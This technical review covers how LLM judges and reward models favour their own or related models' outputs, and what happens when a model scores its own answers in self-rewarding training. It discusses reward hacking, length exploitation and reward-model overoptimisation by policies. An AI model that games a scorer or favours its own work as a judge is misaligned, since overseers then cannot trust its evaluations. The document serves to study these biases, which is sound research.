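Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. Their five reward models included the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, let $s_m(y|x)$ be its log-probability under language model *m*, divided by its length in bytes. The style score is

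$$\Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(y|x)-\operatorname*{median}_{p\neq m}\,s_p(y|x).$$

Subtracting the median removes whatever makes an answer predictable to every model, so a positive score means the answer is more typical of *m* than of the others. Fein and colleagues computed the score for ten Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, using 4,800 answers from a dataset to which 24 language models contributed. They then correlated it with each reward model's scores.

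The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in reward ranks that style accounts for, which is about 1% for a correlation of 0.1 and 4% to 16% for the larger ones. Some correlations were negative, so a reward model can penalise a style as well as reward it. The measure does not control for answer quality, so some of the correlation may exist because certain models write better answers.

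Fein and colleagues suspect that the shared biases come from common preference data. Public preference datasets contain many Llama, Qwen and Gemma answers, and a reward model trained on them could learn to treat their familiar style as a sign of quality. This is plausible, but testing it directly would require reward models trained with and without those answers. Fein and colleagues also cite Malik and colleagues' finding that preference training works better when the reward model and policy have the same base, and suggest that style may be part of the reason. If so, some of the apparent benefit of matching the two could be shared bias.

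Training two models on the same data can hide a bias they share. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of conversations, then had each model compare its own answers with the other's. The models preferred their own answers only 2.1 and 1.1 percentage points more often than a panel of outside judges did. For the official instruction-tuned versions, which learned from different data, the gaps were 6.1 and 7.6 points. Two models that write and judge alike have little opportunity to favour themselves over each other, so low self-preference is compatible with a large shared bias.

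### One model trained on another's outputs

Many developers train a small model (the *student*) on answers written by a larger one (the *generator*), then use a large model as the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) define preference leakage as a rise in the judge's scores for the student that comes from a relation between the judge and the generator. The student picks up features such as tone and format from the generator, and the related judge favours them.

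In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of two pretrained models to imitate each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other. If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of generator *i*, the preference leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right),\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}.$$

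For example, if each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%.

| Generators, also used as judges | Score with Mistral-7B students (%) | Score with Qwen-2.5-14B students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

These scores are averages over two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. The near-zero scores in the last row are ambiguous because the formula compares two judges on the same student, which cancels out both the student's quality and any bias the judges share. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may have no bias toward their students, or they may both favour the same features.

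Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of relation between generator and judge, and measured each with Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

- *The same model* in both roles gave the 23.6% in the table.
- *Inheritance* means that one model descends from the other, through further training or through training on its outputs. Li and colleagues had a student of the judge write the data for a new student. The score was 19.3% when they reused the original prompts and 22.3% with new ones, so the bias survived an extra generation almost intact.
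- *The same family* gave 8.9% when the judge was a close relative, such as GPT-4 Turbo for data from GPT-4o, and 2.8% for more distant ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Judges do not seem to favour their students' answers because they recognise them. When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify their students' answers, they did about as well as guessing. The answers did carry traces of their origin, since a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the bias score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising format lowered it to 9.8%, and neutralising wording lowered it to 11.2%. Surface features therefore explain a good part of the bias for that pair, though rewriting helped less for Llama and Gemini.

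### How can one tell favouritism from quality?

A judge that prefers its own family's answers may be right about them. Chen and colleagues express the problem by splitting a judge's score for an answer into quality plus bias. If δ is the difference in quality between the judge's own answer and a rival's, and *b* is the judge's bias toward its own, the chance that it picks its own is σ(δ + *b*). A high win rate can come from either term. They therefore subtract the win rate given by a *gold judge*, which stands in for true quality:

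$$\mathrm{DBG}=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\big].$$

The gold judge combined the verdicts of three outside language models and agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons. Using its verdicts as the baseline can reverse a conclusion about bias. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate against Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama gave them 50.0% and the gold judge gave them 54.5%. Qwen therefore appears to favour its own answers when compared with Llama, but to underrate them when compared with the gold judge.

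However, this method mistakes incompetence for bias. A judge that flips a coin gives its own answers a 50% win rate, and if they deserve 8%, its DBG score is 42% without any favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for this. They take the questions on which the judge's own answer is the worse one, replace it with another model's answer that is also worse than the rival's, and measure how much more often the judge votes for its own. On AlpacaEval questions, with data released by Chen and colleagues, the Qwen2.5 judges gave these results:

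| Judge size (parameters) | Probability of voting for own worse answer (%) | Excess over another model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3 | 11.9 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that larger judges are less biased, because the DBG score fell from 41.7% for the smallest Qwen model to 2.1% at 14 billion parameters. But in the corrected figures, the small judges look random and the bias grows with size. The comparison is imperfect because the corrected figures cover only questions where the judge's own answer lost. Across four earlier studies that Roytburg and colleagues reproduced, 44% of the experiments showed no self-preference or a negative one after correction, and about half of the original results were no longer statistically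 significant.

Human ratings offer another way to control for quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected them for 5,364 answers by nine models, on six aspects such as completeness and helpfulness, and had the same nine models rate the answers. They then fitted a regression, which in simplified notation is

$$\text{judge's rating}=a_j+k_jS+g_j\,[\text{own answer}]+f\,[\text{same family}]+e_d+\varepsilon.$$

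Here *S* is the human rating, $a_j$ adjusts for how lenient or harsh judge *j* is, $k_j$ measures how closely the judge's ratings follow the human ones, and $e_d$ adjusts for the aspect. The brackets equal 1 when their condition holds and 0 otherwise. The family term excludes the judge's own answers, so $g_j$ measures self-bias and *f* measures family-bias. With $k_j$ = 0.8 and $g_j$ = 0.25, a judge would add 0.65 for its own answer with a human rating of 0.5, and 0.40 for an unrelated model's answer with the same rating.

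GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed self-bias, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured models from their own families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, Llama and Mistral judges showed no family-bias, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower than the human ratings would predict. The positive effects were small, around 0.02 where most average ratings lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but enough to change the order of close competitors. The method assumes that people and judges otherwise have the same tastes. If a judge likes long answers more than people do, and writes long answers, the regression counts this as self-bias. This is a flaw when testing only whether a judge recognises its own work, but it captures a bias that matters when training a policy on the judge's rankings.

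Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoid the need for a quality rating by having every judge family assess every pair of candidate families. They used Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 on 194 prompts, with both orders of presentation, for 9,312 judgments in all. No judge saw its own answers. Each comparison splits one point between two candidates, so the average support that judge family *j* gives candidate family *c* is

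$$P(j,c)=\tfrac12+q_c+u_{jc},$$

where $q_c$ is the candidate's general strength and $u_{jc}$ is the extra support from that particular judge. The obvious measure of bias compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. For family *f* this equals $\tfrac43(q_f+u_{ff})$, so strong families look biased. In the data, the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with candidate strength. Comparing different judges on the same candidate family gives $\tfrac43u_{ff}$, and the strength term drops out.

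| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from other judges | Corrected lift (points) | Uncorrected measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 3.4 | – |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 8.4 | – |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi had the same lift, although the uncorrected measure made one look heavily biased and the other neutral. The average lift was 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). On a subset with human labels, adding the human verdict to the statistical model left the family effect essentially unchanged. However, swapping the order of the answers changed the judges' choice of winner in 55% of comparisons. Awuni and colleagues counted these as ties, which removes the effect of order but also any real preference in those pairs.

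This design still cannot detect a bias that all four families have, because such a bias becomes part of $q_c$ and looks like quality. The panel matched the human consensus on only 57% of the labelled items, so the families could share many errors.

Negative self-preference is common when judges compare answers of similar quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate answers from 20 other models and kept pairs whose ratings differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written the pair. Eight judges had a positive result, nine had a negative one, and three were close to zero. Results ranged from −0.23 for Claude Sonnet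 4.5 to +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat. These results depend on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identifying answers of equal quality, and their ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.66.

Across these studies, Gemma judges tend to show a relatively large bias toward their own answers or family, while Llama judges tend to show a small or negative one. Claude's bias was positive with 3.5 Sonnet and strongly negative with Sonnet 4.5, although the two results come from different methods. A developer therefore can't infer a judge's bias from an earlier version of the same model.

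### Text that the judge finds probable

To look for a mechanism, Awuni and colleagues also computed how probable the first 400 characters of each answer were under the judge. The average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for others, so the typical token was about twice as probable. When they added this difference to the statistical model, the family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They caution that this doesn't show that probability causes 61% of the family effect. The same training data could make an answer both more probable under a judge and more likely to be preferred by it, and probable text may sometimes be better.

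If familiarity with the text drives the bias, removing the written text should weaken it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of written answers, on a task with no correct answer. When the source was hidden, the judges no longer favored their own selections and showed a small bias against them. Labels alone could restore self-preference. Judges raised scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for those labeled as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

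A judge that reads prose can favor its own answers even when it isn't told who wrote them. In medical question answering, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, and removing the scoring rubric did not weaken it. In such cases, the bias probably comes mostly from the text itself.

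### What can selection act on?

Nearly all of these measurements compare answers from different models. In the training loop, one policy writes both answers in a pair, so a bonus for everything written by a related model cancels out. The 6.7-point lift therefore doesn't estimate how fast a policy would drift. A bias can affect the comparison only if it favors features that vary among the policy's own answers, such as tone, format or probability under the judge.

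Probability is a particularly awkward case. Suppose that the scorer and the reference policy have the same base model, and that the scorer adds a bonus of *c* log $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ to each answer's quality. Among equally good answers, the exact update from the first section gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1+c/\beta}.$$

If *c*/β is 0.5, an answer that was four times as probable as another becomes eight times as probable. The policy becomes more likely to write what it already tended to write, even though no answer is better than any other. If the scorer stays the same and the reference is reset each round, the original probability ratio is raised to the power 1 + *tc*/β after *t* rounds. This is only an illustration, because no one in these studies measured *c* for a real scorer, and the association with probability may not be causal. A close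 relation between scorer and policy also does not always push in this direction. A judge with negative self-preference would push a related policy away from the judge's own habits if it also disliked them in that policy's answers.

The most direct evidence from training is a smaller experiment by Li and colleagues. They first trained Mistral-7B on human-written answers, then sampled two answers to each prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini each labeled the pairs, and Li and colleagues trained one policy on each set of labels with DPO. The leakage score averaged 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the students imitated the judges' own answers. When the model was shown example answers at test time, without training on them, the score was −2.7%, so a few points could be noise. If the 5.2% is real, it shows that a policy can pick up some of a judge's preferences from rankings alone. Li and colleagues ran only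 one round, so they did not test whether the effect would grow if the pairs were regenerated from the updated policy.

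## What happens when a model scores its own answers?

A judge from another model family may share some of the policy's habits. When the policy and judge use the same weights, every update to the policy also changes the judge. Developers of these methods hope that training a model to write better answers also makes it a better judge, but it may only make the model more certain of what it already favoured.

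### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using Llama 2 70B. They first trained the model to imitate 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 example judgments. The model had written the judgments itself, but Yuan and colleagues kept only those whose scores matched human rankings. Training used no human preferences after this stage.

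Two rounds of DPO followed. In each, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt, scored each answer three times, and averaged the scores. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, unless their scores were equal. This gave 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second.

The judging prompt used an additive five-point rubric. An answer earns the first point for being relevant, the second for covering much of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth requires a comprehensive, well-organised answer clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth requires expert knowledge and no superfluous material. The fourth point rewards a style the policy already has, and "comprehensive" could easily come to mean "long", although the fifth point should discourage padding.

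| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | Average answer length | Judge's agreement with human rankings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 9.9 | 1,092 | 78.7 |
| After one DPO round | 15.4 | 1,552 | 80.4 |
| After two DPO rounds | 20.4 | 2,552 | 81.7 |

These win rates come from GPT-4's judgments of the model's answers against GPT-4 Turbo's, and they are not corrected for length. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and their verdicts followed the same trend. A third model, Claude 2, determined when to stop training in each round, so the process did not rely only on the model's own scores.

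Both the policy and the judge seem to improve, but neither improvement is certain. Answers more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the win rates. They also leave open whether reward hacking can occur in their setup. Scores on benchmarks with checkable answers mostly fell over the two DPO rounds. Accuracy dropped from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 57.5% to 53.1% on the harder ARC science questions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their training prompts had little to do with such tasks.

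The judge improved by only three points at ranking answers that people wrote. We don't know whether the model also became better at ranking its own, increasingly long answers.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) later replicated the method on a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Over three rounds, the raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while the average answer length rose from 1,549 to 2,871. The length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell back to 24.0%, so the apparent progress after the first round probably came mostly from longer answers.

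Later self-rewarding methods have changed what the model judges. In one, the model also evaluates its own judgments. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual reasoning steps, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. Single steps may be easier to judge correctly than whole answers, but the model being trained still does the judging.

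### Using the DPO reward as a scorer

A model trained with DPO can also score answers without a judging prompt. Its score is the *implicit reward* from the derivation of DPO, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is high for answers that training has made more probable and low for those it has made less probable.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, built a method called DICE on this. They start from a model that has already had one round of DPO on an ordinary preference dataset. In each further round, the policy writes several answers, the implicit reward picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on the pair. Both the score and the training objective use recent models as references. If $\pi_t$ is the policy after round *t*, the score is $\beta\log(\pi_t/\pi_{t-1})$ and the next update starts from $\pi_t$. The exact solution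 is then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y|x)\,\frac{\pi_t(y|x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y|x)}.$$

Each round therefore multiplies a feature's odds by the same factor, as it would with a fixed scorer and a reset reference. If the first DPO round raised the feature's share from 20% to 40%, the next two would raise it to 64% and about 83%. The weights change every round, but they still imply the ranking learned from the original dataset, including its mistakes.

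If both the score and the objective keep the original reference instead, the exact update leaves the current policy unchanged. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that a model trained to reproduce its own reward differences already does so perfectly and has nothing to learn. In practice these methods do change the policy, partly because they replace reward differences with hard labels, which push the margins ever higher. A network may also apply what it learned from the first dataset to new kinds of answers, which would be a real benefit of fresh pairs.

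The implicit reward can be quite biased toward longer answers even when the original data are not. In the UltraFeedback dataset, chosen and rejected answers had almost the same length on average. When Chen and colleagues used the implicit reward to label the policy's own answers, the chosen ones were on average 1,031 characters longer. Part of this gap may come from pairing the best and worst of several answers, which differ more than a random pair. Chen and colleagues then subtracted a penalty proportional to length, tuned to bring the average difference as close to zero as possible, and the difference fell to −21 characters.

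With this correction, DICE raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 8.0 points for a Zephyr model and 9.4 for a Llama 3 model. But DICE also mixes some of the original preference pairs into every round, so the gain does not come from self-scoring alone.

For small models, the implicit reward seems to work better than a judging prompt. Over three rounds on a weaker Mistral-7B model, Zhou and colleagues found that prompted judging left the length-controlled win rate at about 10.7%, while the implicit reward raised it to 14.2%. When prompted to judge, this model was only about 50% accurate on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known labels, compared with 60% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Random guessing would also score 50%, so it is unsurprising that training on the weaker model's labels achieved little.

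### When the score is the model's own probability

The simplest self-score is the log-probability of an answer under the current policy, $r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y|x)$. This is the probability bonus from the previous section with *c* = 1 and no credit for quality. If the current policy is also the reference, the exact update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Suppose a question has two possible answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40%.

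| Round | Favourite (%) | Other answer (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 69.2 | 30.8 | −0.62 |
| 2 | 83.5 | 16.5 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 96.2 | 3.8 | −0.16 |

Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 never changes their order, so the answer that starts out most likely comes to dominate whether or not it is correct. The average score rises the same way in both cases. At β = 0.1, a more common value, a single exact round would raise that answer's probability from 60% to 98.9%.

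Updating the scorer each round also makes probability concentrate faster on the favourite answer. If the initial model remained the scorer and only the reference changed, three rounds at β = 1 would raise the original probabilities to the fourth power and leave the favourite at 83.5%. Self-scoring raises them to the eighth power, because each update also widens the score differences used in the next one.

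This process can still improve a model. Suppose the favourite is correct on 70% of questions, and each question starts with the same 60/40 split. The accuracy of sampled answers starts at 54% and approaches 70% as the probability of each favourite approaches 1. Accuracy rises because the model more often gives the answers it already favoured, not because it learns new ones. On the other 30% of questions, it becomes nearly certain to give a wrong answer.

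Another problem arises when the same answer can be phrased in different ways. Suppose a wrong answer has one phrasing with 40% probability, while the right answer has two phrasings with 30% each. The model starts out right 60% of the time. This falls to 53% after one round of squaring, 39% after two and 17% after three, because the update compares individual texts and not their meanings.

### What do the theoretical guarantees cover?

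Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer what they call the first rigorous guarantees for iterative self-rewarding. They use the log-probability score above, and not the prompted judge of Yuan and colleagues. Let $y_T^*(x)$ be the answer that the final policy finds most probable. Their main theorem states that after *T* rounds with *n* pairs each, with high probability,

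$$\Pr_x\!\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)|x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{u+v_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt n},\qquad u=\frac{1}{\sqrt c},\quad v_T=\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}.$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the policy gives its own favourite a probability of at most 1 − δ. The symbol ≲ hides constants and logarithmic factors. On the right:

- $\kappa_0$ is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the initial favourite's probability. It is large when the initial model has no strong favourites.
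- *c* is the lowest probability that any round's policy gives its favourite on any prompt.
- γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up, over all prompts and rounds.

The theorem also assumes that β is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$ and that the class of models being trained contains the exact solution of the objective. (The paper's objective and its loss use β in opposite ways. The loss matches the convention used here.)

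These assumptions don't require the favourite to be correct. In the 60/40 example, $\kappa_0$ is 1.67, *c* is 0.6 and γ is 0.41 whichever answer is right. After three exact rounds the favourite has a probability above 95%, which counts as success for δ = 0.05 even if it is wrong. So the theorem only bounds how often the policy fails to put high probability on its starting favourite, which may itself reflect a bias.

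Fu and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself rather than fit it to an outside preference. But they also describe the process as "self-correcting" and as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, which does not follow from the theorem. The effect of low initial confidence fades with more rounds, but in the exact update the choice of favourite persists.

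Even the claim about confidence looks weaker than it first appears. Because *c* is a minimum that includes the initial model, $\kappa_0$ can never exceed 1/*c*, so $v_T$ is never larger than *u* and further rounds can at most halve the bound. An initial model with very weak favourites also makes *c* small. This enlarges *u*, which does not shrink with *T*.

Fu and colleagues' lower bound for a single round is more convincing. With too few samples relative to $\kappa_0$, no algorithm can reliably produce a confident model, roughly because the favourite answer seldom appears among the samples. This is useful to know about sample size, but it too concerns confidence. Showing that a confident model gives good answers would require evidence that its favourites are usually right. Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which log-probability rewards did well on reasoning tasks, so this may be true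 in some domains, but it has to be tested empirically because their proof cannot establish it.

### Agreement between successive versions

If a model's own labels are unreliable, it might help to trust them less when they are unstable. In CREAM, short for Consistency Regularized Self-Rewarding Language Model, Wang and colleagues rank five answers to each prompt twice, once with the current model's implicit reward and once with the previous version's. They compute the share of answer pairs that both versions put in the same order, and average it over all prompts to get a consistency rate *C*. The loss is then

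$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{chosen},\text{rejected})+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{rejected},\text{chosen}).$$

This loss is smallest when the policy's implied probability of preferring the chosen answer equals *C*. If *C* is 0.8, training lowers that probability once it passes 80%, whereas with ordinary hard labels a larger margin always reduces the loss. CREAM therefore reduces the overconfidence that hard labels cause, but it uses one rate for the whole dataset and does not single out the disputed pairs.

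Wang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K and four multiple-choice benchmarks, all with checkable answers. They ran Llama 3 for five rounds after an initial imitation stage. The figures are average accuracies.

| DPO rounds | Plain self-rewarding (%) | CREAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| 1 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 75.6 | 83.1 |
| 5 | 68.6 | 82.7 |

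Plain self-rewarding, which used the implicit reward here, gained less than a point and then lost more than 12, so testing only the first round would have shown an improvement. CREAM gained more and lost little afterwards. On the weaker Llama 2 7B, plain self-rewarding fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds, while CREAM reached 50.5%.

It is less clear that CREAM works by identifying reliable labels. Giving each prompt its own rate lowered the two-round result for Llama 3 from 83.4% to 82.2%, though it should have helped if agreement identified the good pairs. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, since a rate based on five answers is a rough estimate. A constant rate chosen by hand reached 81.3%, so softer labels help somewhat even when they don't depend on agreement.

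One table gives the first round's average consistency rate as 0.39, but another gives 0.73 for what appears to be the same step. If training used the 0.39 rate, the loss gave more weight to the reversed labels than to the model's own, yet accuracy rose.

An outside scorer made much more difference to the weaker model, Llama 2. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-scoring with a separate reward model and the correct answers to the benchmark training questions, Llama 2 reached 59.4% after two rounds, nearly nine points above CREAM. Llama 3 reached only 82.1%, slightly below CREAM, and its score fell a little in the second round despite the better labels.

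### Agreement between two scorers in one model

A single model can score answers in two ways, as a prompted judge and through its implicit reward. In self-rewarding runs on Mistral-7B, Zhou and colleagues found that the two methods chose different answers on about half of all new pairs, with the rate rising slightly over three rounds, from 49.5% to 52.5%. If one scorer guesses at random, the two should disagree about half the time, however accurate the other is, so the disagreement need not count against the implicit reward.

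Their method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), has both scorers assess each pair again during training. An added loss penalises disagreement between their predictions and rewards confidence, which keeps both from settling at 50%. DPO then trains only on pairs where the two agree. To reduce other biases, Zhou and colleagues average the predictions from four versions of the judging prompt, which combine two wordings with both answer orders, and penalise length in later rounds.

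Over three rounds, SCIR raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%, compared with 14.2% using the implicit reward alone and 15.9% using an external reward model. Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate rose from 22.1% to 35.0%. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the last round from the second-round model without parts of the method. The result fell to 22.7% without the consistency loss and to 22.4% without the selection of agreed pairs.

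These are large gains, but a GPT-4 model judged them, and the base model's answers still doubled in length. Scores on GSM8K and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely moved. Zhou and colleagues reasonably attribute this to a low learning rate and unrelated training prompts, but it leaves no checkable improvement to support the win rates. The advantage over the external reward model is also hard to interpret, because SCIR relabelled its pairs throughout training while the comparison used labels made once per round.

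### Can a model agree with itself and still be wrong?

Two scorers can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. Suppose that each labels a share *a* of pairs correctly, and that they agree on a share *A*. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the accuracy of the labels they agree on is

$$\frac{a-\tfrac12(1-A)}{A}.$$

If both scorers are 70% accurate and their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs, and the labels they agree on are 84% accurate. If they instead agree on 92% of pairs, the agreed labels are only 72% accurate, barely better than one scorer's 70%. When each scorer's accuracy is fixed, more agreement makes the agreed labels less reliable, because the scorers share more of their errors.

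CREAM's figures are close to the second case. After its first DPO round, the average consistency rate reached 0.92, while Wang and colleagues report that ranking accuracy stayed at or below 70%. If both figures held for the same pairs, both versions would support the wrong label on at least 22% of them. This is only a rough guide, because they measured the two figures on different sets of answers. Successive versions also tend to agree because training has changed little between them, and if training stopped entirely, the consistency rate would be 1.

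The log-probability example is the extreme case because its updates never change the order of the answers. Successive versions therefore agree on every pair from the first round onward. CREAM's rate would be 1, its labels would stay hard, and it would not stop a wrong top-ranked answer from becoming certain.

Agreement between scorers is still useful. When two answers are about equally good, small random changes in the weights can reverse their order, and disagreement then correctly indicates that the label is noise. Zhou and colleagues found that labels on which both of their scorers agreed were more accurate on RewardBench than either scorer's labels alone. With SCIR on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the accuracy of agreed labels also rose over the rounds, so the added agreement was not merely shared error. In plain self-rewarding on the same model, however, the accuracy of agreed labels gradually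 fell, a decline that could be detected only with RewardBench's outside labels.

Two internal scorers can easily share a bias toward longer answers. DICE and SCIR both subtract an explicit length penalty rather than rely on self-scoring to correct this bias. They could do this because the bias was already known and length can be measured by counting characters. A shared preference for confident wording or flattery would be harder to measure, and no comparable penalty would remove it.

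## Does retraining the scorer on new outputs correct its bias or entrench it?

Unlike a length penalty, retraining the scorer on the policy's latest answers could correct biases that nobody has identified, because those answers should include whatever the policy has learned to exploit. Its success depends mainly on where the new labels come from. An outside judge can mark an exploit as the worse answer, but labels that the loop produces itself mostly repeat the old scorer's ranking.

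### How a fixed scorer loses accuracy

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) measured how a scorer's accuracy changes as a policy trains against it. It used four small text-generation tasks, such as fitting as many different nouns as possible into a short answer, for which a program computes the true reward. It trained a reward model on 50,000 correctly labelled pairs, then kept the model fixed and used it to rank the policy's new answers. On most tasks, the model's accuracy on those answers fell during training, at times to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

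The likely reason is that the policy's answers no longer resembled those the reward model had learned from. The pairs may also have become harder to rank as both answers improved. But a second reward model, which kept receiving correct labels for new answers, stayed better than chance throughout, so the later pairs could still be ranked.

A scorer that is getting worse can still be useful. In all four tasks, given the same 50,000 pairs, a policy trained on fresh answers ranked by the fixed reward model beat one trained only on the original pairs.

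### Retraining with outside labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what happens when an outside judge labels new answers in every round. Their policy was Pythia-410M, a small language model with 410 million parameters that had first learned to imitate good answers. Each round had four steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
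2. A gold judge, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, marked the better answer.
3. A new reward model with only 70 million parameters learned from these labels.
4. A policy trained against the small reward model for 6,000 steps, using PPO instead of DPO.

The experiments ran for four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every configuration. The KL penalty's weight was only 0.0001, so the policy could move very far from its starting point, which made over-optimisation easy to see.

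In the first round, the gold judge's score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it ended below zero. When Wolf and colleagues restarted each round from the initial policy, the fourth-round score stayed positive even at those divergences, regardless of how they combined the old and new labels. The small reward model's scores also moved closer to the gold judge's with each round. But the gains shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four in every configuration.

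Wolf and colleagues looked for where the small reward model still failed by comparing the distribution of its scores with the gold judge's, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. The two distributions grew more alike as the policy's answers approached those in the latest training set, then diverged as the policy moved further. Each retraining therefore makes the scorer accurate around the previous policy's answers, but the next policy moves beyond them. The distributions diverged fastest in the first round, so later scorers held up better.

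The same gold judge supplied the labels and measured the result. The test instructions were new, so memorised answers can't explain the gains. But if the gold judge favoured lists, each round would train the small reward model to match that preference more closely, and the measured result would still improve. Retraining in this experiment brought the scorer closer to the source of its labels, which helps only to the extent that the source is right.

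Wolf and colleagues relate the loop to *performative prediction*, the study of models that change the data on which they are later tested. Let $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ be the distribution of prompts and answers that results from training a policy against a scorer with weights $\phi$. The scorer is stable if retraining it on those answers gives back the same weights:

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi^*)}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big],$$

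where $\ell$ is the scorer's training loss. Repeated retraining provably converges to such a point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and if small changes in $\phi$ change $\mathcal{D}$ only slightly. Policy training generally breaks the last condition, because a small change in the scores can produce a very different policy. Nothing therefore guarantees that the loop settles. Even a stable scorer could be wrong, because $\ell$ counts errors against the labels and not against true quality.

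### What to carry over between rounds

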